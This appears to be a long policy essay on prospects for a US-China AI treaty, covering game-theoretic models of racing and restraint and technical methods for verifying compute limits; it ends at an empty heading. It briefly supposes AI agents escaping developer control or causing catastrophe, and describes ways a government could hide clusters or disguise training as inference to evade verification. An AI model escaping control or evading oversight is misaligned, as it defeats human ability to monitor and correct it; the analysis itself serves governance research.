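The agent incidents of 2026 are a first, mild test of whether a crisis speeds up agreement. By early December, four to five months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, governments had not agreed on an AI equivalent of the 1986 convention, which they wrote in about the same amount of time.

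Governments had taken smaller steps, such as Australia's planned reporting law, Norway and Finland's call for an institution, and the incident channel between the United States and China. The channel is the closest equivalent so far to the Chernobyl convention, but it is not binding and covers only two countries. The incidents only partly explain the channel, since the two governments were already discussing AI guardrails in May.

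The US government has shown that it can act quickly on its own. In June, before OpenAI's first disclosure, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*. Anthropic could comply only by disabling them for everyone. The same month, President Trump signed an order that only asks some developers to submit new models for voluntary review 30 days before release. The government used emergency power over one company without accepting a general rule, national or international.

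This outcome is unsurprising given Chatham House's conditions. The physical and financial harm was small, and China was not among the known victims. Experts disagreed about how far ordinary engineering failures were to blame. The safety institutes could study what happened but had no authority to respond across borders. MIRI had already published a complete treaty, and ministers in Seoul had described the relevant danger two years earlier, but the governments that responded did not use either text as the basis for negotiations. This suggests that preparation matters only once leaders badly want an agreement.

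A larger shock might still have a larger effect. The 2026 incidents show that modest harm leads to modest steps, but they are little guide to what would happen if an AI agent shut down hospitals in several countries. Even then, judging by the record, a duty to warn would be more likely than a limit on training.

### Is AI enough like the bomb?

People who want an AI treaty often point to nuclear arms control. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, for example, has called for an AI equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* replies that the treaty has failed on its own terms, because there were five recognised nuclear-armed states when countries ratified it and four more have acquired the bomb since. In this view, American power was the main limit on the spread of nuclear weapons. Allies such as Japan and South Korea chose not to build them because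 they expected the United States to defend them, it says, and some of their politicians are now reconsidering.

Counting all four countries against the Non-Proliferation Treaty is too harsh. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and Israel probably had a weapon before the treaty entered into force. North Korea joined and then left. South Africa built nuclear weapons, dismantled them and joined in 1991. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and nine have it today. The argument that American alliances also limited the spread of nuclear weapons is much stronger. The treaty and the American guarantees worked at the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. No outside power could offer the United States and China a similar guarantee.

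Whether nine nuclear states count as a success also depends on the danger a treaty is meant to prevent. A campaigner who believes that one uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone would see a treaty that let four countries through as a disaster, but someone who wants to slow the spread of AI hacking tools could be quite satisfied with the same record. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also a poor model for limiting the leading countries, which a treaty on frontier AI would have to do.

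The other common objection is that AI is harder to police than nuclear weapons because it needs different materials. Muhammad Amir, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, accepts arms control as a model for red lines and crisis channels but not for enforcement, because a warhead programme needs rare materials and visible facilities, whereas AI depends on data, algorithms, computing power and skilled people spread around the world. Within a year of Washington restricting China's access to advanced chips, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing fairly advanced ones for a Huawei phone. Amir would concentrate on rules that each country benefits from keeping whatever its rivals do, such as crisis communication and human control over lethal force. A rule on crisis communication would resemble the Chernobyl convention. Human control over lethal force has fared badly in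 the autonomous weapons talks, so at least some governments do not see it as in their interest.

The reply is that advanced chips are scarce too. In the Hoover Institution paper *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026), who wants a new détente based on AI arms control, lists physical limits on the AI race, including the number of leading chip factories, the number of advanced lithography machines (which print circuits onto chips) and the supply of electricity. Nearly all of the most sophisticated chips come from Taiwan. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and China cannot buy them, so it cannot make the best chips cheaply or in large numbers. On this view, the SMIC example shows that a determined country can get around restrictions on a small scale, but that would not be enough to match the largest American training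 runs.

Chips are in one way easier to control than uranium, because many countries mine uranium and few can make advanced chips. But companies and universities already own huge numbers of chips for ordinary work, while highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses. Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer chips, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb has changed little in decades. Chip scarcity may therefore give governments a means of control for several years, but not indefinitely.

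Scarcity also creates a danger. Ferguson compares the present to 1945–1949, when only the United States had the bomb, and fears that China might act before the American lead becomes decisive, for instance by taking control of Taiwan's chip industry. The comparison is imperfect, since Anthropic estimates that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months, far sooner than the Soviet Union matched the bomb. But if the comparison holds, an early treaty looks less likely. The Soviet Union rejected the offer Baruch made during the American monopoly, and the first treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals came in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

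## Why rivals agree or refuse: the theory

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why a rival refuses an agreement at one time and signs it at another, as the Soviet Union did with nuclear limits. It also gives a fairly exact condition under which two governments that distrust each other would both prefer to hold back on frontier AI. Whether the United States and China meet that condition depends on quantities nobody has measured and on some difficulties that a simple game leaves out.

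### A game with two choices

Suppose two states each choose either to Race, by developing frontier AI as fast as possible, or to Restrain, without knowing what the other will do. If both make the same choice, they end up level, which each values at V. If only one races, it gains a lead worth W and its rival falls behind, which is worth L. W is greater than V, and V is greater than L. There may also be a catastrophe, such as the loss of control over a superintelligence, which would reduce each state's payoff by C, whichever of them caused it. Its probability is p if both race, q if only one does and r if neither does, with p the highest and r the lowest.

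Each state's expected result is the value of its position minus the expected cost of a catastrophe:

| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The state restrains | V − rC | L − qC |
| The state races | W − qC | V − pC |

A state that expects its rival to hold back will do the same if V − rC is at least W − qC. Rearranging this gives the main condition:

(q − r)C ≥ W − V

The left side is the expected damage the state would add by racing alone, and the right side is what it would gain from the lead. Each state counts only the damage to itself, so it may race even when the added expected damage to both countries outweighs its gain.

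If the state expects its rival to race, holding back is worthwhile only when (p − q)C is at least V − L. This condition is usually harder to meet, because the rival has already created most of the danger and one state's restraint removes little of it.

### When racing always pays

Let V = 0, W = 10, L = −10, p = 0.10, q = 0.08 and r = 0.02. These values are illustrative, as are the results calculated from them. The table shows what one state can expect when a catastrophe is ten times as bad as falling behind (C = 100) and when it is twenty times as bad (C = 200).

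| What the two states do | C = 100 | C = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | −2 | −4 |
| This state races alone | 2 | −6 |
| This state restrains alone | −18 | −26 |
| Both race | −10 | −20 |

When C is 100, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, racing gives a state 2 instead of −2, and if the rival races, it gives −10 instead of −18. Both states therefore race and get −10, although both would prefer the −2 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each gain by informing on the other. A non-binding declaration cannot solve it, because a state that fully believes its rival's promise still does better by racing.

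With C at 200, a state that expects its rival to hold back gets −4 by holding back too and −6 by racing, so it holds back. A state that expects its rival to race still does better by racing. There are now two stable outcomes, one in which both hold back and one in which both race. This is a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together but each is tempted to go after a hare if he doubts the other will stay. The game becomes a stag hunt when C reaches about 167.

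Trust can change a state's choice in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma. With C at 200, a state should restrain itself only if it thinks its rival is at least 75% likely to do the same. With C at 300, a one-in-three chance is enough, and above 500 a state would restrain itself even if it were certain its rival was racing. Dialogue and declarations could therefore help two governments that already greatly fear a catastrophe, but would do little for two that don't.

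### Catching a cheat one time in three

Two states in the prisoner's dilemma can still keep an agreement if each is likely enough to catch the other cheating. With C = 100 again, suppose that a state detects its rival's secret race with probability d and immediately races too. A state that cheats gets 2 if undetected and −10 if detected, an average of 2 − 12d, while keeping the agreement gives −2. The agreement therefore holds if d is at least one third. A one-third chance is enough because, compared with keeping the agreement, a state gains 4 by cheating undetected but loses 8 if it is caught.

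Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, reaches almost the same figure, about 32%, in *Agreements Have a Clock*, which uses a more elaborate model of a pause between a leading country and a follower. The closeness is partly luck, since Gan also chose the payoffs for illustration. Deterrence at this level doesn't ensure safety, because a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

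An agreement also becomes harder to sustain over time. In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that began cheating after one year would need only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. The leader then has less time to notice and respond, so it needs more monitoring. In the example, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

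These dates depend on the chosen inputs, but the reasoning applies to any pause that lets companies keep buying chips. The dates would come later if the pause also limited the growth of compute, and sooner if the countries were of similar strength. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

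*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement's stability depends on how much the first party to break it can improve its chance of winning the AI race. By that measure, verification helps even if it cannot prevent cheating, because it makes a large head start harder to build.

### What a lead is worth

The one-in-three result assumes that a lone lead is worth 10. If it were worth 20, each side would have to catch cheating 64% of the time, and if it were worth 50, 85% of the time. Detection must also come early enough for the rival to catch up. States often enforce bargains without inspectors because they can retaliate later, but rivals could not retaliate if the first superintelligence gave its owner permanent control.

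Some models make restraint almost impossible. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A state that slows down for safety always loses security if its rival doesn't slow down too, so both cut safety to the minimum. The formula leaves out any catastrophe that harms both sides, so the race is built into the model's assumptions. The paper's justification is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while loss of control lies in the future. Governments may think this way, but that doesn't show they are right.

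The political scientist James Fearon argues the opposite in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), essays commissioned by the RAND Corporation and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that even very advanced AI would not let one nuclear power conquer another. The attacker would have to destroy nearly all of the enemy's nuclear weapons in one untested attack, or stop every weapon from getting through. The defender could hide submarines, deploy more decoys or even smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities beforehand. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

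If Fearon is right, getting ahead and falling behind both matter less than many people assume. Halving both payoffs in the illustrative game, to 5 and −5, lowers the value of C at which mutual restraint becomes stable from 167 to 83. The two states with C at 100 would then be in a stag hunt, even though they feared AI no more than before. Fearon also thinks that Washington and Beijing could share an interest in keeping AI-designed biological and chemical weapons away from terrorists, as Washington and Moscow did in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. But AI that could design a pathogen would also be very valuable in medicine, which makes it much harder to restrict.

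Nuclear deterrence is a strong reason to doubt that an AI lead would be decisive in war. It is little reassurance about AI that acts on its own, a problem on which Fearon offers no considered view. Leaders may also not believe the deterrence argument. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND points out that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do, whether or not they are correct. A government that thought its rival was about to win permanently might attack the rival's data centres first. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to oversell the military power of AI, but companies seeking investment have a strong incentive to oversell it.

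### When the danger is shared

Supporters of a treaty answer the prisoner's dilemma more directly by arguing that governments have underestimated the cost of catastrophe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. It puts the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15% and allows its cost to exceed the whole benefit of winning. When the perceived cost is low, both states race. As it rises, the race can become a game of trust, and eventually one in which each state pauses in its own interest. A smaller prize for the winner also makes a pause easier, as does some uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, because racing might then fail.

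Lee Kwang-hyung, a former president of the South Korean university KAIST, made a similar argument in the Korea JoongAng Daily in September 2026. Lee accepts that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma and that Washington fears China more than it fears AI. But he argues that China's leaders want social stability about as much as they want to catch up, and that they would see it threatened if AI hacked state institutions or spread disorder. He thinks moral appeals to stop competing will fail, and that an agreement becomes possible when each government sees that controlling AI serves its own interests.

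But both governments have to see this. Suppose China's C is 200 and America's is 100. The United States will race whatever China does, and China will then race too, so one doubtful government is enough to bring back the race. Monitoring could still hold an agreement together, because China would respond to American cheating by racing. Now suppose China's C is 600. It would restrain itself even while the United States raced, so its threat to respond would be empty, and the United States could take the lead without China racing in response. Gan similarly finds that if a race is dangerous enough, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower until safety research has made a race more survivable.

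Unequal starting points cause a similar problem. A freeze is worse than parity for the country that is behind. If a freeze were worth 3 to the leader and −3 to the follower, with everything else as before, the leader would hold back once C passed about 117, but the follower would do so only once C passed about 217. Between those values, the follower would cheat on an agreement that the leader was willing to keep. Roussel and colleagues also find conditions under which the leader pauses and the follower races. This pattern fits Stalin's refusal in 1946 quite well.

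Roussel and colleagues cite open letters from scientists and a 2023 poll as evidence that fear of AI is growing. In the poll, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. Two of the seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. This evidence is relevant to what voters might accept, but the outcome of the game depends on what a few leaders in each capital believe. Roussel and colleagues themselves say there currently appears to be limited room for a moratorium.

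Experts also disagree about whether a fast race is the main danger. Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that rivals are more likely to miscalculate during a long period when neither knows what the other has, so faster and more visible progress could be safer. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that speed itself makes companies cut corners, and notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said they might relax safeguards if competitors did. Kreps assumed that key governments could watch one another's progress and that full human-level AI was 15 to 30 years away. Neither assumption looks reliable now, so Brundage has the stronger case for the next few years.

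### Inspections and secrets

Even two governments that wanted a monitored agreement might refuse the monitoring. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals spend so much on weapons, with military spending of about $2.7 trillion in 2016, when many could keep the same balance by agreeing to buy fewer. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain this, because a state can let its rival inspect it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections had no side effects, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

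But inspectors also learn things that could help their government win a war or an arms race. The inspected state must be open enough for its rival to detect cheating, but not so open that the rival would gain more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the agreement. Sometimes no level of openness meets both requirements. In the illustrative game with C at 100, an agreement improves each side's result by 8, from −10 to −2. A government that expected to lose more than that from exposed secrets would refuse to sign, even if inspectors could catch every violation.

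Iraq is the starkest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, who wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that handled both weapons concealment and his personal security. American intelligence had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

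Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and could be counted in the dockyards by spies. They never agreed to limit aircraft, because a factory making airliners could soon make bombers, and only close inspection could reveal the difference. Britain opposed such inspections partly because they would have shown its ally France how weak British defences were. Similarly, Cold War talks on limiting strategic missiles succeeded once satellites made it possible to count them. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did require inspections, but only after the United States dropped its demand to go anywhere at any time. The two sides agreed on narrower visits and a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones.

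Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think AI is one of the hardest cases for arms control. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) sets out the general theory, which they apply to AI in the RAND collection. Civilian and military AI look alike and are part of almost everything a modern state does, so inspectors who learned enough to confirm compliance would also learn economic and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. By contrast, inspectors who visit a nuclear power station learn little about an army. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that an IAEA for AI would not work for the most advanced models.

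This seems too sweeping. Brundage, in the same collection, thinks governments can verify limits on frontier systems by accounting for how companies use the most advanced chips. A large data centre is hard to hide, so it resembles a battleship more than an aircraft factory. It is much harder to see what its chips are computing, and a ban on research into better training methods would be harder still to check. Coe and Vaynman's theory therefore suggests that states are more likely to agree to limit large clusters than algorithms. They name three things that could ease the conflict between checking and secrecy: a trusted third party that reports only whether a state is complying, better ways of observing from a distance, and more open societies.

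### Companies as players

The simple game treats each country as one player, but private companies build most American frontier AI, and they compete with one another as well as with China. A government might keep its promise of restraint while one of its companies secretly broke the limit. If its rival found out, it might respond as if the government had ordered the violation. Each state would therefore have to monitor its own developers before it could make a credible promise.

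Vaynman and Volpe think companies could also help bring about cooperation, and propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and firms. The cartel would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI through special hardware, digital markers or separate networks. Members could require the same separation from countries that wanted their technology or protection. Firms would join because governments might pay more for approved systems, shut other firms out of profitable markets and help pay for compliance.

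A cartel would not need nearly 200 states to agree, and it could reduce the fear that an ordinary product conceals a weapon. But it would not limit how capable a model became. Correctly labeling a model as civilian would not make it any less dangerous if it escaped its developer's control. Smaller companies and countries would also have good reason to suspect that the leaders had written the rules to keep them out.

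### Whether any terms would suit both sides

Leicht, who doubts that the major powers will accept binding limits before a crisis, thinks the stag hunt is the wrong model. In Leicht's view, no large AI power gains from terms that the others could accept, whereas safety advocates tend to assume that some arrangement would satisfy everyone and only has to be found. Washington wants things from other countries, such as factories, military bases and help with export controls, but it doesn't want them to do more about AI. Smaller countries have little to offer in return, and their proposals can look like attempts to catch up.

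Governments also disagree about how important AI is, and they keep changing their minds. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law on a minor subject. Once AI drew wide attention, senior politicians reopened compromises that officials had settled, and the law nearly failed. The same could happen repeatedly to a treaty negotiated over several years. Leicht would instead keep short, narrow texts ready for a crisis, much as Chatham House recommends.

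Part of this argument now looks dated, because support for the Norwegian and Finnish call makes it harder to say that smaller countries do not care. The claim about American incentives is stronger, but it leaves out the main thing a treaty could offer Washington, which is regulation of Chinese companies. The United States can already regulate its own. If American leaders came to fear an AI accident in China as much as they fear China winning the AI race, they would have a reason to negotiate, since domestic law could not address that risk. So far they have shown much more fear of China winning, so Leicht's conclusion still fits the record.

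Incentives can also change with the people in office. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader, can make arms control between adversaries possible. But no change of American president is due before the end of 2028.

### The sovereignty objection

Many Americans would object to a pact with Beijing regardless of the game theory. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty To An International Committee* (2026) attacks a statement in which more than 1,200 AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to pace frontier development. It argues that China would sign vague terms and ignore them, and that no inspector could find out, so the agreement would slow only the United States. It also argues that Americans would be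 handing decisions about their own economy and medicine to unelected experts, probably from the leading companies, who could write rules that their competitors could not meet.

*Dossier* compares this with the Paris climate agreement, in which the United States promised early emissions cuts while China promised only that its emissions would peak around 2030. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because countries chose their own targets in Paris and each country's promise held even if others fell short. An AI agreement could suspend each side's limits as soon as the other broke them. The United States has also left the Paris agreement twice, so signing did not take away its freedom to decide.

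The complaint about an unelected committee is strong against a regulator that could overrule Congress, but much weaker against a bilateral agreement in which the United States keeps a veto, as in MIRI's later draft. In any arms agreement, a country gives up some freedom of action in exchange for limits on a rival. Americans can accept or refuse that exchange through their own constitutional process.

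The worry about unequal openness is more serious. In the United States, journalists, courts and disgruntled employees would probably expose a large secret project before long. China has far fewer such safeguards, and Coe and Vaynman note that American officials had the same worry about the Soviet Union. In the illustrative game, deterring cheating requires a one-in-three chance of exposing it. An agreement that exposed American cheating nine times in ten but Chinese cheating only one time in five would therefore not deter China. The United States would then need inspections in China that revealed more than it could learn from outside, and China would have to decide that it could accept what the inspectors saw.

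## Could compliance be checked? Technical studies of verification

The more governments could learn from satellite images, sales records and sensors attached to chips, the less inspectors would have to see. Researchers have studied this question since about 2024, almost entirely in theory. They mostly agree that rival governments could monitor the largest data centres fairly soon if they admitted each other's inspectors, and that nobody has a reliable way to find small hidden ones. Whether that is good enough depends mainly on how low a treaty sets its limit.

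### What a verifier has to know

A verifier needs to know where the world's AI chips are, what the declared chips are computing, and whether anyone has undeclared chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the measures in eight earlier proposals according to these needs. Most concern declared sites, and far fewer would help find undeclared ones. Barten also helped write the conditional treaty.

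The rule has to be something an inspector can check, such as "no training run above 10²⁴ operations" rather than "no dangerous AI". *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by American, Chinese and other researchers, treats translating broad goals into checkable claims as a separate step. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that even perfect proof that a developer stayed under a compute limit would not show that the limit prevents harm. This warning applies to every method below.

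### Counting chips

A chip registry would start at the factory, where officials would record each chip as it left the production line. They would then follow it through testing and packaging and confirm its arrival at a declared data centre. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips and does most of the specialised packaging, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-speed memory. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a registry to work today because there are so few plants that governments could halt production at any they could not monitor. China's own chip factories would also have to admit foreign monitors or stop production.

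Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks the industry, could link 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would identify many of these owners and leave around a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest possible hidden cluster. This bound is loose, since a million chips could be more than enough for any training run that a treaty might want to stop. Governments with access to private sales records should be able to tighten it.

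If the registry worked, no new chips could reach hidden sites, so governments would need to search for existing hidden chips only once, when the treaty began. Any chips they missed would still become more useful as training methods improved.

Chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay in its answers would show roughly how far it was from each server. But according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), someone who extracted the chip's secret identifying key could fake its answers. Scher and Thiergart would start with inspectors who count chips by hand and install cameras to make sure the chips stay put.

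### How visible are 100,000 chips?

A large cluster is hard to hide because it uses so much power. A Lenovo rack of 72 Nvidia B300 processors, a current model, draws 135 kilowatts, so 100,000 of the processors would draw 187.5 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds 14% for other computing equipment on the site, for a total of about 214 MW. Cooling and other overheads multiply this by 1.2 to 1.4 at peak, bringing it to about 260–300 MW.

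187.5 MW × 1.14 × 1.2 ≈ 257 MW

187.5 MW × 1.14 × 1.4 ≈ 299 MW

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* compares a gigawatt to the power used by about a million American homes, so this site would use as much electricity as about 280,000 homes. The next generation of chips needs more power. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allow 5 MW for every 1,152 Rubin processors, or about 434 MW for 100,000.

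Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW, and the B300 site would be more than 25 times that size. Nearly all the electricity becomes heat, which is usually removed by equipment that stands outdoors. Epoch AI's researchers counted seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated that the towers could remove 210.5 MW of heat. A permit document gave almost the same figure. By that measure, the 100,000 processors would need seven to ten such towers. The site would also have rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which would help distinguish it from a warehouse.

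Images can also reveal a company's mistakes or exaggerations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of a site in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus site in Memphis with the companies' announcements, and found inconsistencies. But images do not show which chips are inside, who is using them or what they are computing. They can also mislead. Epoch AI once estimated that a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin used an implausible 1.5 gigawatts, because its researchers had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

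On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. This is a good result for a research group using mostly public sources. But it finds many sites through news reports, permits and company announcements, which a government hiding a data centre would try to avoid.

### Why smaller sites are harder to find

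Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how a site's appearance changes as it shrinks, measuring size in H100 chips, a standard unit among researchers. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

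Electricity records also become less useful for smaller data centres. By one 2023 estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough for investigators to check each one. It has between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as the smallest of these. Investigators would also need the local electricity company's help, which a government hiding a data centre would be unlikely to allow.

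A lower compute limit means that smaller sites matter. The table compares the ceiling in MIRI's draft, 10²⁴ operations, with the one in *A Narrow Path*, 10²⁷. It assumes that an H100 runs at half its peak speed of about 2×10¹⁵ operations per second.

| H100s at the site | Approximate power | How easy it is to find from above | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Hard to hide, even deliberately | 3 hours | 4 months |
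| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable unless someone hides it | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Resembles an ordinary commercial building | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive features | 4 months | 320 years |

Satellites could therefore do much of the monitoring under the higher ceiling, since a site small enough for them to miss would take years to exceed it. They would be nearly useless under MIRI's ceiling, which hardware that fits in a shipping container could exceed in four months. Negotiators who chose the higher ceiling would eventually have to lower it, though. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, what takes 10²⁷ operations now will take 10²⁴ in a little over six years.

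A government could also split up a large cluster. About 30 sites, each drawing under 10 MW, would hold the 100,000 B300 processors. Training one model across many sites is slower and more difficult because the chips have to exchange a lot of data, but the methods are improving. Scher and Thiergart think that as few as 5,000 chips in one place could contribute to a prohibited run, so they would rather follow the chips than search for buildings.

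### Checking what declared chips are doing

Once inspectors know where a cluster is, they still have to find out whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions on an existing one. Scher and Thiergart's main method is "compute accounting". The owner keeps a record of what every chip did, inspectors test the record, and the owner then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

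This requires very complete records. Suppose a site with 10,000 H100s could account for 95% of its work over 30 days. The other 5% would equal 500 chips working for a month, which at half speed could perform about 1.3×10²⁴ operations, enough to break MIRI's ceiling every month. Those chips would need decades to reach a ceiling of 10²⁷.

Inspectors could test the records by rerunning a sample of the declared work and comparing the results. They would need a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak the owner's code, and nobody has built one. Analysts can sometimes avoid looking at the code by measuring the electricity a chip uses, since training a model and using it to answer questions produce different patterns. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes one of the few physical tests so far. A researcher recorded the current drawn by an Nvidia H200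 while it trained models, answered questions with them and did unrelated work. In some recordings, training was hidden inside work declared as answering questions. This is the right kind of test because it involves an attempt to cheat, but a single chip is much easier to monitor than a data centre with thousands.

Another proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), is to monitor the cables that carry data in and out of a data centre. A monitor records a time-stamped "hash" of all this traffic, a short code that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data. If inspectors later ask about a particular day, the owner has to show that the declared work produces the same codes. The inspectors learn only about the work they ask to check. The method does not cover undeclared data centres.

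Scher and Thiergart are most hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Inspectors would let groups of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside world. A group could still answer questions, because text contains little data, but could not join thousands of other chips in a large training run. Engineers could do this with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code. How well this works again depends on the ceiling, since one group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations by itself in about three months but would need some 250 years to reach 10²⁷.

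The conditional treaty relies on safety tests, so inspectors also have to know that the model they test is the same one the company trained and released. Newer Nvidia chips have a protected area that can run only code both sides have approved, without showing either side the other's data. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to withstand a determined government.

### Building the checks into the hardware

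Monitoring devices inside or beside the chips would be harder for owners to fool. One design adds a secure processor that saves samples of the chip's memory, controls which other chips it can connect to, and destroys the chip if someone opens the enclosure. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to chips already in use. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) still lists checks on chip use among the methods that need substantial research first.

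Trust in the supplier is another problem. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, so Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect that an American monitoring device also spied on them or could switch their chips off. Baker and colleagues therefore want open designs that experts from both sides can inspect, and a way to confirm that the finished chip matches the design.

### People who know what happened

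Governments could begin physical inspections, the simplest kind of verification, almost immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as deployable now, although they take a lot of staff and cannot be continuous. Some of the many people who work on a frontier model may also be willing to talk.

Scher's main model is the American securities regulator's whistleblower scheme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could also offer asylum to informants and their families. Inspectors could interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows them to do with staff at chemical plants. An official from the researcher's own country would be present to prevent abuse, but would probably also discourage the researcher from saying anything useful. Lie detectors are less promising,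 since scientists have not established that they work reliably for screening staff.

The chemical weapons treaty also gives its members the right to demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse. No government has used this right. An AI treaty might well include the same clause, and governments might be just as reluctant to use it, because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing and would invite a counter-accusation.

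### Six layers, and which of them exist

Baker and colleagues give the most systematic account of how these methods could support one another. They reviewed the research, interviewed 18 experts and described six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle confirm compliance without the others. Their scheme covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so it would not intrude on smaller projects or detect them.

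| Layer | How it would work | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip records what it runs | Some versions are common, but none is secure enough yet | Insecure chips may need replacing |
| Taps on the network between chips | A device copies the traffic and compares it with the declared work | Needs research and manufacturing | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
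| Sensors for power and similar signals | Analysts check that the declared work accounts for the power used | Needs research and secure places to do the analysis | Owners might disguise one kind of work as another |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations in secret | Ready | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Ready | Staff may lie successfully |
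| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal hidden projects | Already in use | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The researchers found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they expect that a capable government could get around the three technical layers until research advances substantially. A treaty that took effect in 2028 would therefore probably rely mostly on inspectors, informants and spies, supplemented by satellites.

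A government could also weaken several of the six layers at once. If it confined a secret project to a few hundred loyal people and isolated them from the outside world, it could defeat both whistleblowers and interviews and make spying harder for other countries. Network taps and power sensors would not help, because inspectors can install them only at sites they know about. The layers therefore overlap more at declared data centres than at hidden ones.

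### Putting inspectors inside the companies

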